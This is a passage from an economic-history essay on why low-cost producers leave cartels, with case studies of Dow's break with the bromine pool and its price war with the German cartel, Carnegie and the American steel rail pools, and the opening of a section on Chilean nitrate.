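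Paying B to close also creates a new commitment problem. Once B has scrapped its plant, it can't threaten to compete, so A has little reason to keep paying. B would want its money in advance, and the simplest way to arrange that is to sell A the whole business. Many American industries ended their price wars through such mergers. Dow and the Germans could not easily merge, partly because German state governments owned several of the bromine producers.

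### Old profits and ideas of fairness

A is asking B to give up almost three-quarters of the 450 it earned until recently, so the new quotas look attractive to B only if it compares them with the 100 it would earn by competing. A cannot offer B anything close to 450, because in any agreement without payments that gave B that much, A would earn at most about 935, far less than the 1,600 it could earn by leaving.

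Firms that accept competition as the starting point can still disagree about how to divide the gains. Martin and colleagues set out several rules that economists have proposed. Under equal relative gains, both firms' profits rise by the same percentage. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each firm a gain in proportion to the most it could gain if it had the market to itself. An equal split gives both firms the same profit. Applied to A and B without side payments, the rules give these results:

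| Rule | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement (Cournot competition) | 1,600 | 100 |
| Equal relative gains | 1,730 | 108 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 1,626 | 150 |
| Equal split | 605 | 605 |

A would argue for equal relative gains and B for Kalai–Smorodinsky. Both firms do better under either rule than by fighting, so they could settle on either one. But if B insists on equal profits, A will leave the cartel.

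Laboratory experiments suggest that people are drawn to equal profits. In *Collusion and bargaining in asymmetric Cournot duopoly*, Fischer and Normann had pairs of participants act as sellers with unequal costs. The price was 91 minus the sellers' combined output. The sellers could not make side payments, and they could communicate in only some treatments. Without communication, they failed to cooperate and produced roughly the Cournot quantities.

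In an earlier version of the study, in Fischer (2017), *Essays on Repeated Strategic Interactions and the Organization of Multinational Firms*, talking raised the sellers' joint profits above the Cournot level, but nearly all of the gain went to the high-cost seller. Of the bargaining rules that the study tested, only the equal split predicted the outcomes satisfactorily.

In another treatment, participants competed for the low-cost role. The low-cost sellers then earned more, perhaps because both sides felt they deserved to, and pairs often colluded by producing equal amounts. This treatment is the closest to a process innovation, since an innovator can also argue that it earned its advantage. But producing equal amounts would not keep A in the cartel, because A would earn only about 1,013 if A and B each made 22.5 units.

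In these experiments, the sellers' costs differed from the start, so the high-cost seller had no earlier, larger profit to defend. The results are therefore better evidence that ideas of fairness affect bargaining than that firms resist giving up profits they used to earn.

Low-cost sellers also did poorly in an experiment by Fonseca, Huck and Normann (2005), *Playing Cournot although they shouldn't*, in which sellers could choose when to commit to an output. In theory, the low-cost seller should have committed to a large output first and left its rival to adjust. But the low-cost sellers failed to become leaders, and average output stayed close to the Cournot level.

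How sellers communicate also matters. Harrington, Hernan-Gonzalez and Kujal (2013), in *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion*, put participants in fixed groups for at least 40 periods. In each period, sellers chose a price and the maximum quantity they would sell. They could make a limited number of units for 10 each and any further units for 54. In some groups, all sellers had the same number of cheap units, while in others some had more. Competition would have led to a price of 54 or 55, and the sellers' joint profit was highest at a price of 102.

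Some groups of sellers could not communicate, some could announce prices without being bound by them, and some could chat freely online. Price announcements let sellers coordinate on a high price only in pairs with equal costs. Sellers who could chat freely reached high prices whether or not their costs were equal, and also in groups larger than two. The benefit of chat over price announcements was greater when sellers' costs were unequal.

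Members whose costs have diverged thus have more to discuss than the price, and they may find it harder to agree on a new division of sales through public signals alone. But the cost differences in this experiment were mild, and all the sellers preferred the same price, so they had only the division of sales to argue about. A and B would also disagree about the price, since A's monopoly price is 55 and B's is 70.

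Harrington and colleagues suggest that a seller may reject a deal that leaves it earning much less than the others, even if it would earn more than it would under competition. If so, the members with the most cheap capacity could end up with the smallest shares of sales. The participants in their study were college students, and managers who answer to shareholders might care less about what a rival earns.

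## Bromine: Dow Chemical leaves the American pool, 1902

The Dow Chemical Company kept its letters, minutes and cost reports, so the bromine industry shows in unusual detail why a low-cost producer leaves a cartel. Levenstein (1995), in *Mass Production Conquers the Pool* and in the article on bromine price wars discussed earlier, reconstructed the case from these records, which mostly show Dow's side.

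The case broadly fits the theory. Dow's process halved the cost of making bromides, the company wanted to sell more than its agreement allowed, and the price collapsed when Dow left the pool. But Dow had cooperated with the pool for eight years before leaving, and by then it could have had a larger quota.

### The pool and its two distributors

Bromine is a liquid element that nineteenth-century producers extracted from brine, or underground salt water. Most American customers bought it as potassium bromide, a powder that people took for headaches and nervous complaints. About a dozen small firms near the Ohio River made all the country's bromine as a by-product of salt. As they expanded, the price fell from $4.50 a pound at the end of the Civil War to 20 cents in 1884.

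The following year a pool called the National Bromine Company contracted to buy all the bromine these firms made. It resold nearly all of it to two distributors, Mallinckrodt of St. Louis and Powers & Weightman of Philadelphia, which turned it into potassium bromide and sold that at a common price. The pool lapsed in 1891. After a long price war, an Ohio businessman named W. R. Shields organized a similar pool.

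The second pool was very effective. Levenstein estimates that a single seller using the Ohio River process would have charged about 39 cents a pound for potassium bromide, while 12 firms in Cournot competition would have charged about 21. Under Shields's pool, the price averaged almost 41 cents.

The two distributors made this possible. Chemical buyers often couldn't judge quality and suspected that cheap products were bad, so they bought from firms they trusted. A producer that left the pool would therefore have had trouble finding customers. The distributors also knew the market well enough to notice secret sales.

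The salt industry shows how much this mattered. The Ohio River firms also joined salt pools, which usually broke down within a year or two. Salt buyers could easily judge quality and any local merchant could serve them, so a producer had little to lose by selling outside the pool.

The bromine pool's contracts didn't limit how much the Ohio River firms could make, and the distributors bought more than they could sell at the pool's price. As *Vertical Restraints in the Bromine Cartel* explains, they stored the surplus instead of letting the price fall, and used it to threaten cheats and newcomers. They also agreed with the German bromine cartel that each side would stay out of the other's market.

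### A cheaper process without customers

The Ohio River firms heated brine, removed the salt and then extracted the bromine. They shipped it in small glass bottles, which the distributors had to empty one by one before combining the bromine with potassium.

Herbert Dow, a young chemist from Cleveland, found a way to release the bromine with electricity, without first removing the salt. He first succeeded on January 4, 1891, in Midland, Michigan, according to Invention & Technology's *First Electrolytic Production of Bromine*. Science History Institute's *Herbert Henry Dow* describes a secondhand generator driven by a flour mill's steam engine. The treated brine dripped onto burlap sacks, a current of air carried off the bromine vapor, and iron or an alkali then captured the bromine.

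Dow's process ran continuously and produced bromide salts in the same plant. To be efficient, though, the plant had to be at least ten times as large as a typical Ohio River plant, so he needed to sell a lot.

According to company records, making a pound of potassium bromide this way cost 8 cents. Levenstein puts the cost under the old process at 16.6 cents, made up of 0.85 pounds of bromine at 12 cents a pound, 0.6 pounds of potash at 4 cents a pound, and 4 cents of other costs.

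Both figures should be read with some caution. The estimates of the old process's costs came from Dow, a competitor. The report with the 8-cent figure appears to date from about 1901, after years of improvements, so Dow's advantage may have been smaller at first.

Dow's cost advantage was still large. In the worked example, firm A had reason to leave the cartel once its costs fell by about 9% under Cournot competition, or 25% under price competition. So a producer with half its rivals' costs should have had no interest in a restrictive agreement.

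In 1892 Herbert Dow and his backers refounded their failed business as the Midland Chemical Company, which offered potassium bromide at about 60% of the usual price. Drug wholesalers told him they had no demand for an unknown brand. The company struggled for two years, and Dow lost his job as general manager.

Shields had already written to Midland in December 1892, offering to buy its product on the same terms as everyone else's if they could agree on the amount. He warned that he could cancel his contracts with the other producers if a newcomer appeared, and that the distributors would not continue unless everyone took part. Midland knew that the price of bromine could fall if the pool ended, because it had dropped to 15 cents that September, before Shields organized the pool.

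In 1894 Midland agreed to sell all its output to Mallinckrodt and Powers & Weightman at a fixed price. The contract limited Midland to 100,000 pounds a year. Because Midland dealt directly with the distributors and not with Shields, it never formally joined the pool, and neither did the Dow Chemical Company, which later took over Midland. But the contract worked like a quota, whereas the Ohio River firms could sell the pool as much as they made.

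### Eight years under contract

The arrangement rescued Midland. The company immediately began paying dividends of 12% to 40% a year on the face value of its shares. Its cap had risen to 225,000 pounds by 1902.

The cap still left much of the plant idle. Levenstein's article on price wars gives slightly different figures for the mid-1890s. It reports that the cap rose from 150,000 to 200,000 pounds between 1894 and 1896, while Midland could have made more than 350,000.

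When the contracts came up for renewal in 1896, Midland considered leaving the pool. It also considered taking control of the Ohio River firms' output by buying their bromine or paying them not to produce. That would have moved production to the cheapest plant, much as A does in the worked example by paying B to stay closed.

The distributors responded that they had about 800,000 pounds of bromine in storage, equal to some 17 months of national production, and threatened to put it on the market if Midland refused to cooperate. Midland asked for proof, and Shields showed his books to one of the company's founders. Midland's treasurer, B. E. Helman, warned his colleagues that a fight would ruin them if the surplus was really that large.

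Midland also looked for other distributors. Merck, a well-known drug company, turned it down in 1897, and only small, little-known firms were interested. That year Midland signed a five-year contract with Mallinckrodt and Powers & Weightman that capped its output at 200,000 pounds a year.

The distributors kept buying from the Ohio River firms rather than buy everything from Midland, the cheapest producer, and share the savings. They expected the Ohio River firms to stay in business for some time. If the distributors stopped buying from them, someone else might buy their bromine and export it, which would upset the agreement with the Germans. The distributors also didn't want to depend on a single supplier.

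Levenstein's earlier article stresses Midland's lack of customers as the reason it stayed, while the later one stresses its fear of a price war. The two problems reinforced each other, because a small company with no loyal customers was poorly placed to survive a price war. The lack of customers was probably more basic, since Midland had already tried and failed to sell at a 40% discount, whereas nobody ever tested the threat to release the stockpile.

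Midland used its years under contract to fix its weaknesses, hiring chemists who lowered its costs further and starting research on new bromine products. In 1900 Herbert Dow combined Midland with the Dow Chemical Company, which he had founded in 1897. Dow Chemical bought Midland for more than three times what Midland's shareholders had paid in. That year Dow Chemical also built a new bromine plant with about 20 times the capacity of most Ohio River plants.

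Profits from the pool's high prices paid for part of this. In 1901 Herbert Dow told a shareholder that the company's profits were closer to 12% than to 6%, but that everything above 6% went into construction. As long as the distributors needed Dow's cooperation, they could do little to keep the pool from helping this future rival grow.

### The break in 1902

By 1902 respected distributors wanted to work with Dow. Merck wrote to ask for a meeting, and Rosengarten & Sons, one of the oldest chemical firms in the country, agreed to sell Dow's bromides, which were now purer as well as cheaper than those made from Ohio River bromine. Dow gave up the guaranteed price of its old contracts and accepted a percentage of whatever Rosengarten charged. Dow could now take that risk because it was larger and had several products.

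Dow kept to its agreement, waiting until its contract expired in August before supplying its new distributors. It also seems to have wanted prices to stay high, since it chose Rosengarten partly for the firm's reputation for not cutting them.

Mallinckrodt and Powers & Weightman nevertheless expected Dow to undercut them, so they lowered their prices first. Potassium bromide fell from 44 cents a pound to 25 in six weeks. Levenstein (1997), in *Price Wars and the Stability of Collusion*, calculates that the price dropped by 32% in a single month after adjusting for general changes in chemical prices. The war ended when Dow and Mallinckrodt promised each other by letter not to undercut the price published in the industry's trade paper. Although Dow's departure led to the price war, Levenstein attributes the war mainly to suspicion rather than to a dispute over shares.

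The pool ended in October, when Shields's contracts with the Ohio River firms expired and the parties didn't renew them. The distributors continued to cooperate informally, but less successfully. In 1903 Dow tried to raise the price and its new distributors followed, but Mallinckrodt and Powers & Weightman refused. For 21 weeks, sellers quoted very different prices, at first anywhere from 25 to 43 cents. Excluding price wars, the price averaged about 29 cents from the end of the pool to 1905, compared with about 39 cents under the two pools.

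Mallinckrodt and Powers & Weightman had asked Dow to renew its contract and would have let it sell more, so a small quota does not easily explain the break. In December 1907 Herbert Dow told his board that the company might have sold as much as 500,000 pounds a year through them at 24 cents. He defended leaving because the alternative was to "play the part of second fiddle". By then the company was selling about a million pounds a year, at much lower prices.

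A rough calculation suggests that the offer was good. Suppose Dow's costs were 8 cents a pound and the distributors paid 24. The old cap of 225,000 pounds would have earned Dow $36,000 a year, and a quota of 500,000 pounds would have earned it $80,000. A million pounds at the average American price in 1907, 14 cents, would have earned only $60,000. Dow sold some of its output abroad for more than that, but it also had to pay its own sales staff. Leaving looks much better than keeping the old quota, but during the later price war with the Germans it may have earned Dow less than the larger quota would have.

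Herbert Dow was defending his own decision five years later, so hindsight may have affected his account. But other evidence supports his claim that the company wanted its own customers. The contracts had prevented the company from dealing with the people who used its products, which made it hard to develop new products. After the break, the company made finer granules for the makers of the popular medicine Bromo-Seltzer, supplied chemicals for extracting gold, and worked with Kodak on film.

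Dow's bleach business developed in much the same way. Dow sold its bleach through distributors that had ties to its competitors. One of them, Edward Hill's Son & Company, responded to low prices from Dow's British rival United Alkali by selling Dow's entire output for the coming year very cheaply. United Alkali then raised its price. In 1904 Dow stopped using distributors for bleach and opened its own sales office. Several other American firms also made bleach with electricity, so a uniquely cheap process was not Dow's only reason for selling directly.

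The bromine distributors could offer Dow a larger quota much more easily than they could offer it customers of its own. Dow had stayed in the agreement because it lacked those customers, and it could have left sooner if it had been able to build up its own sales while under contract.

### The war with the German cartel

The end of the pool left Dow Chemical free to deal with the Germans directly. In August 1902 Hermann Jacobsohn, who represented the German cartel, visited Midland. He and Herbert Dow agreed that Dow Chemical would not export potassium bromide to Europe and the Germans would not export it to the United States. Herbert Dow confirmed the agreement by letter that October, but promised only that the company would do its best to prevent exports that the Germans had not been told about in advance.

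Dow soon began exporting in secret. Its bromides were now pure enough to meet European standards, and European prices were high.

The Germans first tried to stop the exports by cutting their European price to 27 cents a pound. They thought Dow's costs were about 25 cents, roughly three times the figure in Dow's own records. After about a year, Dow's foreign sales were still growing. In 1905 the Germans offered potassium bromide in New York at 15 cents, half the going price. After paying an import duty of 7 cents, they kept at most 8 cents before selling expenses.

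The war lasted 201 weeks, and the price fell as low as 13 cents. Levenstein's earlier article gives an average of 10 cents for 1908. Either price was well below the cost of making potassium bromide from Ohio River bromine. In January 1908, Dow was the only American bromine producer still operating.

Dow responded by largely withdrawing from the American market. It stockpiled bromide powder and shipped more crystals to Europe, where prices remained higher. It had $300,000 of bonds outstanding, which might have made it need cash quickly, but its president, A. E. Convers, was wealthy and assured Herbert Dow that money would not be a problem. Convers reasoned that the price would eventually recover if they made the market unprofitable for everyone except Dow.

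The war gave the Germans good evidence that Dow's costs were low, but they had a reason to keep fighting even after they knew this. In 1908 Herbert Dow reported that the Germans followed a rule he had not heard before, that a firm could claim under a truce the share of the market it could win in a fight. Under this rule, every sale made during the war strengthens a firm's case in later negotiations, so both sides have a reason to keep prices low.

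Dow's representatives crossed the Atlantic three times before the two sides reached an agreement in November 1908.

### A new cartel with Dow in it

Dow and the Germans agreed to set prices jointly throughout the world. The Germans left North America, and Dow left Europe in return for the annual payment mentioned earlier. In October 1909 Dow accepted one-third of sales in the rest of the world. The effect on the American market was dramatic:

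| Year | American bromine output (thousands of pounds) | Average price of potassium bromide (cents a pound) |
|---|---|---|
| 1901 | 552 | 46.0 |
| 1902 | 514 | 42.3 |
| 1903 | 599 | 26.3 |
| 1905 | 1,193 | 15.0 |
| 1907 | 1,379 | 14.0 |
| 1909 | 570 | 19.0 |
| 1911 | 652 | 30.2 |
| 1913 | 572 | 39.0 |

Output more than doubled after the pool ended, then fell by more than half between 1907 and 1909. By 1913 it was close to its level under the pool, and the price had recovered most of its losses.

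Dow also made peace with the distributors. In 1908 it signed ten-year contracts to supply Mallinckrodt, Merck and the merged firm of Powers-Weightman-Rosengarten with all the bromine they needed. The distributors promised not to buy from the Ohio River producers. Dow kept the right to sell directly to several medicine makers and large industrial customers.

This arrangement gave Dow much of what it had wanted in 1902, while its distributors still earned a share of the profits. A similar deal might have kept Dow in the old pool. But Dow had not yet proved it could manage without Mallinckrodt and Powers & Weightman, so the two firms had less reason to offer such terms. They might also have found it hard to abandon the Ohio River firms while those firms were still producing.

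To deal with the remaining Ohio River firms, Dow first kept the American price at 19 cents, too low for anyone to make potassium bromide profitably from their bromine. Then, in May 1910, it contracted to buy the whole output of all but one of them, and the price began to rise. Mallinckrodt also agreed to arrange stricter purity standards, which Dow could meet and the Ohio River firms could not.

The new cartel was better at enforcing its rules. When bromide turned up on the wrong continent, the members had it analyzed to identify the maker, and the offender paid compensation. The agreement also allowed them to punish violations with price cuts, but they never did. The agreement lasted until August 1914, when the First World War cut the Germans off from their foreign customers. Herbert Dow offered bromides to two British firms, and two days later his company raised its price without telling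 the Germans, for the first time since 1908. The Germans could no longer punish Dow, and neither side knew when they would do business again.

### The popular version

People often tell this story as a lone inventor's victory over a cartel. The historian Burton Folsom did so in *Herbert Dow and Predatory Pricing* (1998), published by the Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market organization. His shorter *Herbert Dow Destroys Predatory Prices* (2025) repeats most of that account. In both, the Germans threaten Dow for selling abroad and flood America with cheap bromine. Dow secretly buys it and resells it in Europe at a profit until the Germans give up.

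Much of this is true. Dow was a small company facing a much larger cartel, and the Germans did cut prices to try to force it out of foreign markets. They failed, which supports Folsom's main argument that predatory pricing, or selling cheaply to drive out a rival, is harder than it looks.

But both versions leave out Dow's 1902 agreement with the Germans and its eight years of cooperation with the American pool, when high prices helped pay for the company's development. In Folsom's telling, Herbert Dow refused to accept the rule against selling abroad and told Jacobsohn that he knew of no such rule, but he had agreed to it in writing two years earlier.

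The evidence for the reselling scheme is less clear. Levenstein describes Dow stockpiling its powder and exporting its own crystals. Folsom quotes a letter in which Herbert Dow describes the company using all its own production to supply foreign customers, which is consistent with Levenstein's account. The company might also have bought German bromine, but the quotation does not show it.

The accounts differ most in how the story ends. Folsom writes that the 1908 agreement left the rest of the world open to competition, but Dow and the Germans fixed prices there too and later divided the sales between them. FEE's version adds that low-priced bromine had become "a fact of life", but by 1913 Americans were paying three times the lowest price of the price war.

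## Steel rails: Carnegie, Illinois Steel and the American rail pool, 1875 to 1897

Rails made up the bulk of the American steel trade in the late nineteenth century, and about a dozen large mills made most of them. Andrew Carnegie's company was probably the cheapest producer. It did not leave the rail pools early, as Dow left the bromine pool, but grew while the main pool was running, which suggests that low costs alone are not enough to break a cartel. When that pool collapsed in early 1897, Carnegie's great rival, Illinois Steel, made the public price cut that led to the price war.

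### How the pools divided the market

Railroads wanted steel rails because they lasted far longer than iron ones. The Bessemer process made steel cheap enough for rails by burning the carbon and silicon out of molten pig iron, the crude iron from a blast furnace. One mill's rails were much like another's, and a tariff protected American producers from foreign competition.

Lamoreaux, in *The Competitive Behavior of Small Versus Large Firms*, explains why such producers formed pools. Their mills had high fixed costs, so a mill that cut output when demand fell had to spread those costs over fewer tons. It could do better by lowering its price and taking sales from other mills. If they all did this, the price could stay below full cost for a long time, because mills kept running as long as it covered materials, labor and fuel.

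*The Steel Rail Trust Revived*, an undated newspaper report apparently from the 1880s, describes how rail producers met Carnegie in Pittsburgh and divided the next year's output among the country's twelve rail mills. They expected demand to be about half the previous year's, so they planned to reopen all the mills, limit production to expected demand and charge less. The meeting revived a pool they had formed in Atlantic City two years earlier.

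Members could also pay one another. *The Inside History of the Carnegie Steel Company* (Bridge, 1903) includes part of the company's accounts for 1899, which list a payment of $123,983 from the rail pool. The company paid assessments to other pools, including those for steel beams and axles. Such payments could compensate a member for selling less than its share or for leaving a mill idle, but the reason for the rail pool's payment is not in the accounts.

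Carnegie denied all this in public. He told a trade paper that steel makers had never had any general understanding and never would, because Congress would respond by abolishing the tariff. Yet he was counting on a pool quota in his private forecasts by the start of 1878.

Bridge had once been Carnegie's literary assistant and wrote the book partly to lower his reputation. *New Danger to the Trusts*, a 1903 newspaper article, warned readers that Bridge was strongly biased. His cost and price figures come largely from the company's records, so they are more trustworthy than his opinions of people.

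### How Carnegie's costs fell

Carnegie's rail mill, the Edgar Thomson works, opened near Pittsburgh in 1875. Its designer, Alexander Holley, had more experience with Bessemer plants than anyone else in the country. The superintendent, William Jones, ran the machinery faster and replaced it whenever better equipment became available. In the first half of 1881 the mill made 65,087 tons of rails, 50% more than a year earlier.

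Jones also invented a container that held up to 150 tons of molten iron between the blast furnaces and the Bessemer converters. The iron stayed molten, which saved the fuel and time previously needed to reheat it.

Carnegie had learned detailed cost accounting at the Pennsylvania Railroad. According to Voteview's lecture notes, *Andrew Carnegie*, he installed scales throughout his ironworks to find where they wasted material, and compared each man with others doing the same job. At Edgar Thomson, the manager William Shinn drew up monthly cost sheets that were exact to a hundredth of a cent.

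These sheets led to savings. Shinn noticed that the iron moulds for casting steel added about 60 cents to the cost of a ton, because they cracked after fewer than 20 uses. He developed a tougher metal that lasted 60 uses or more, which cut the added cost to 15 cents. The company kept the mixture secret for some years.

Its blast furnaces used hard driving, which meant blowing in hot air at high pressure to make more iron. The lining wore out in about three years, compared with twelve in a British furnace, but the extra output more than paid for replacing it. Voteview cites the economist Peter Berck's estimate that in 1890 a hard-driven furnace could pay for itself in two years.

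Carnegie later secured his own raw materials. His partner Henry Clay Frick brought in a large coke business, which supplied fuel for the furnaces, and in the 1890s the company acquired iron mines near Lake Superior. According to a 1911 antitrust petition by the United States government, by 1901 Carnegie's company owned five-sixths of the Oliver Iron Mining Company, a fleet on the Great Lakes, just over half of a railroad from Lake Erie to Pittsburgh, and 11,000 coke ovens.

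The table combines Bridge's figures up to 1882 with later ones from Voteview and from Berglund (1907), in *The United States Steel Corporation*.

| Period | Carnegie's cost (dollars a ton) | Price of rails (dollars a ton) |
|---|---|---|
| September 1875 | 57.00 | 66.50 |
| January 1877 | 46.70 | 49.00 |
| December 1877 | 40.40 | 40.50 |
| December 1878 | 36.50 | 42.50 (average for the year) |
| 1879–1882 | 34.00–38.50 | 56.30 |
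| 1889–1890 | 25.00 (1889) | 31.75 (1890) |
| 1899 | 12.00 (claimed) | up to 35.00 |

Charles Schwab, who ran Carnegie's main mills in the 1890s, gave the $12 figure. It appears in Bridge's chapter on the partners' attempts to sell the company, so Schwab had reason to be optimistic.

Costs at Carnegie's mill fell by 36% between September 1875 and December 1878. In the worked example, a smaller fall was enough for firm A to leave its cartel. But firm B's costs stayed the same in that example, while Carnegie's rivals were also making rails more cheaply.

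Holley had designed or rebuilt several of the rival plants, and many of their managers had trained together. They sent one another news of their production records, and Jones described his methods to British steel makers in 1881. Carnegie's managers also learned from their rivals. *The Early Years to Homestead* (Warren, 2007) describes how Schwab visited Illinois Steel's South Chicago works in 1890 and saw a mill for rolling steel ingots that he thought could handle 30% more than any other in the country. He then proposed spending $21,368 to make his own mill as much like it as possible.

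Berglund reports that the cost of making Bessemer steel ingots fell by about 36% between 1891 and 1898. Producers generally benefited from cheaper ore, better machinery, and lower wages during the depression that followed the financial panic of 1893. Carnegie's company had been cutting wages before the panic. In October 1891 Schwab negotiated new pay scales that saved $8,771 a month, or about 32 cents a ton at the previous year's rate of production.

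Carnegie probably had the lowest costs, but his advantage is much harder to measure than Dow's. It came from many small improvements, most of which a well-run rival could copy.

### The story of the smallest share

In a popular story about Carnegie, the rail makers met in the 1870s to set quotas and offered him, as the newcomer, the smallest one. He demanded a share equal to the largest because his costs were the lowest, and the others gave in when he threatened to undersell them if they refused.

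This would be an ideal example of a low-cost producer using its outside option to win a bigger quota, but the evidence is weak. Bridge's chapter on the mill's finances from 1875 to 1888 draws on Carnegie's private letters and forecasts but doesn't mention the scene. Bridge had little interest in recording Carnegie's triumphs, so the omission doesn't disprove the story, but it means that the best collection of early figures on the mill doesn't support it.

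Carnegie's mill made only about 6,000 tons of rails in 1875, at $57 to $58 a ton, and its costs were still above $50 for most of 1876. Bridge gives no comparable figures for rivals, so we cannot check whether Carnegie could truthfully have claimed the lowest costs that early. The claim would have been more plausible by 1878, when his costs had fallen by a third.

In 1876 Carnegie told a colleague that he expected the price of rails to fall to cost for a while and that "some concerns must stop", so the mill should accept any order above $52.50. A producer that expects to survive a price war has less to fear from leaving a pool.

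The best evidence of Carnegie's actual quota is a rough forecast from the beginning of 1878, in which he expected the pool to allot him 60,000 tons for the year. Warren's figures for 1879 imply that American mills made about 490,000 tons of steel rails in 1878, so his share would have been about 12%, compared with 8% if a dozen mills had divided the total equally. The quota was also 40% more than his mill had made in 1877, so the pool can't simply have held him to his past sales.

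This suggests that Carnegie had won a good share by 1878, though not necessarily the largest. His quota was still well below what he could produce. In March 1878 the mill made 7,383 tons of rails. At that pace, it would have filled the year's quota in about eight months.

### Growth during the pool of 1887

The rail makers formed a new pool in 1887 that lasted, with changes, until 1897. Edgar Thomson's share of American rail production in these years roughly shows how the pool's division of the market changed. That share may have differed from the mill's quota, since a member could have sold more than its quota and paid the others for the difference.

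| Years | Edgar Thomson's share of American rail output |
|---|---|
| 1885–1888 (average) | 11.0% |
| 1889 | 18.4% |
| 1891 | 20.5% |
| 1892 | 21.5% |

Carnegie's share almost doubled while the total market shrank. American mills made 2.1 million tons of rails in 1887 and 1.5 million in 1892. If Edgar Thomson's share in 1887 was its average of 11%, its output rose from about 230,000 tons to 330,000, while the combined output of the other mills fell by more than a third.

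Other producers made room by leaving the business. Lamoreaux counts 14 firms making steel rails in 1887 and only 6 in 1893. Some of the rail mills could be refitted to roll other shapes, as Carnegie had already done at Homestead. He bought the troubled works in 1883, after its new rail mill had threatened to become a serious competitor, and converted the mill to make beams two years later. In 1890 his company also bought a rival steelworks at Duquesne, paying with bonds that the plant's profits soon covered.

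The pool may have paid some firms to close their rail mills. The 1899 accounts show that a rail pool could transfer money, but not who received payments earlier in the decade or how much they received.

The two leading companies cooperated closely at times. In September 1891 Frick told Jay Morse of Illinois Steel that Schwab had just inspected a possible new rival, the Maryland Steel Company's works at Sparrows Point. Frick promised to bring a full report to New York, including Schwab's estimate of how much the plant could make.

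The pool also controlled prices well. Lamoreaux finds that it charged $30 a ton in the early 1890s, lowered the price in steps to $22 after the panic of 1893, and raised it to $28 in 1895. Each new price took effect within two months and then held for at least six. The $28 price lasted at least 16 months, though the country was still in a depression.

The division of the market had changed greatly in Carnegie's favor by 1892, and the pool lasted more than four years after that. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that an outdated quota drove him out.

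### Why the pool collapsed

According to Levenstein, who draws on a 1985 book by Lamoreaux, Illinois Steel cooperated with the pool through the worst years of the depression. It then came to believe that railroads would buy many more rails at a lower price, which would increase the whole industry's profits. When the pool refused to change its policy, Illinois Steel openly cut its price and forced the others to respond. Levenstein dates this price war to 1896, while Lamoreaux's article dates the pool's collapse to early 1897.

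This explains who cut the price and why they did it publicly rather than secretly. Levenstein adds that the price war proved Illinois Steel right about demand.

That last claim is doubtful for a price cut as deep as the one that followed. By 1898 rails were selling for as little as $17 a ton, according to Berglund. Suppose they cost $12 to make, as Schwab claimed a year later. The profit per ton would be $16 at a price of $28 but only $5 at $17, so sales would have to more than triple to keep total profit the same. If rails cost more than $12 to make, sales would have to grow even more.

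Sales could have grown that much only if they had fallen very low before the price war. Lamoreaux notes that output did not return to its 1887 level of 2.1 million tons until 1899. For output to have more than tripled by 1898, it must have been below about 660,000 tons before the war, less than half of what the mills made in 1892. Illinois Steel could still have been right that a smaller cut, to perhaps $24 or $25, would be profitable. In that case, it would have started a war that took the price much lower than it wanted.

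Cost differences may partly explain why the members disagreed about the price. In the worked example, firm A prefers a price of 55 once its costs have fallen, while firm B still prefers 70. The most efficient rail makers would likewise have wanted a lower price than the others, even if everyone had agreed about how much railroads would buy. Illinois Steel was a large producer with an excellent plant, so its costs may have influenced the price it wanted.

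Carnegie's cost advantage explains the outbreak of the price war less well. If the company had been fighting for a larger quota, it would probably have cut its price first. But its low costs did make a price war less dangerous for it than for most of its rivals. The pool also made fighting more attractive to any efficient mill by raising the price to $28 while production costs were falling, which increased the profit on each extra ton.

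Excess capacity and the depression broke up the pools in wire nails and tinplate. Lamoreaux argues that rails were different because the number of producers had fallen and output had not expanded. The timing is also evidence against the depression as the main cause of the rail pool's collapse, since the pool held together from 1893 until at least 1896. Weak demand may still have made Illinois Steel more willing to try a lower price, because it left mills with unused capacity.

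The evidence therefore suggests that a dispute over pricing policy was the immediate cause. Lower costs probably widened that dispute, but the records do not show that Carnegie left because his quota was too small.

### From a renewed pool to United States Steel

Lamoreaux thinks historians have exaggerated the importance of the breakdown, because the rail makers easily renewed their agreement in 1898. Rails still sold for only $17 that December, but a year later the price had reached $35. The renewed agreement may have contributed, although a boom in demand raised other steel prices at the same time. Billets, the semi-finished steel bars that mills rolled into other products, rose even more sharply, from $16.25 to $39.50. Rails then fell to $26 in late 1900.

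By this time the industry was consolidating. In September 1898 a new holding company, Federal Steel, acquired Illinois Steel and several other businesses. The government estimated in its petition that Federal Steel controlled about 15% of the country's steel ingot production, compared with at least 18% for Carnegie's company. Other mergers combined the leading makers of wire, tubes and tinplate.

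Carnegie's company was formidable because it was large and could expand into new products. *Works Owned by Carnegie Steel Co* put its capacity at 3.25 million tons of steel a year in about 1900, far more than the whole country's output of rails in 1892. In 1899 its managers discussed a pipe works at Conneaut, on Lake Erie, which would have competed with the newly formed National Tube Company, which had about 90% of the country's tube production.

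In 1901 the banker J. P. Morgan organized the United States Steel Corporation, which bought both Carnegie's company and Federal Steel, along with many of the other new combinations. Berglund writes that the organizers wanted to steady the industry's profits and prevent a threatened fight between companies that had mostly made different products, so the merger was a response to more than the old dispute over rails.

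It worked very well for rails. Their price rose to $28 soon after the merger and was still $28 when Berglund wrote six years later. Prices of other steel products kept changing. During 1901 alone, billets rose from $21.50 to $24, fell to $23.50 and then rose to $27.

The merger also ended any dispute over quotas between Carnegie's mills and Illinois Steel's, which now had the same owner, and it left Carnegie himself unable to make further demands.

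But buying out the low-cost producer was expensive and did not keep others from competing. Berglund considered United States Steel heavily overvalued and thought its debts might threaten its future. Independent producers had already begun building plants during the boom of 1899 and 1900, and the new corporation owned only about two-thirds of the known iron ore around Lake Superior. After six years, its share of the country's steel trade was no larger than at the start.

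## Chilean nitrate: the Guggenheim process and the end of quota sales in the 1920s

Independent mills kept United States Steel from increasing its share of the market, but outsiders did far more damage to the producers of Chilean nitrate. In the 1920s these producers faced two new technologies. The Guggenheims, an American mining family, introduced a cheaper way of extracting nitrate in Chile, while European chemical firms were making fertilizer from nitrogen in the air.

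In 1927 the Chilean producers gave up their quotas and joint sales. The chemical firms had much more to do with this than the Guggenheim process did, so it is a weak example of an innovator breaking a cartel.

### Quotas that members could trade

Nitrate is a salt that farmers use as fertilizer and armies need for explosives. Nearly all the world's natural supply lies in the desert of northern Chile, in a salty rock called caliche. In 1884, producers there began making agreements to limit output. González Miranda lists five such agreements by 1906, with periods of free production between most of them.

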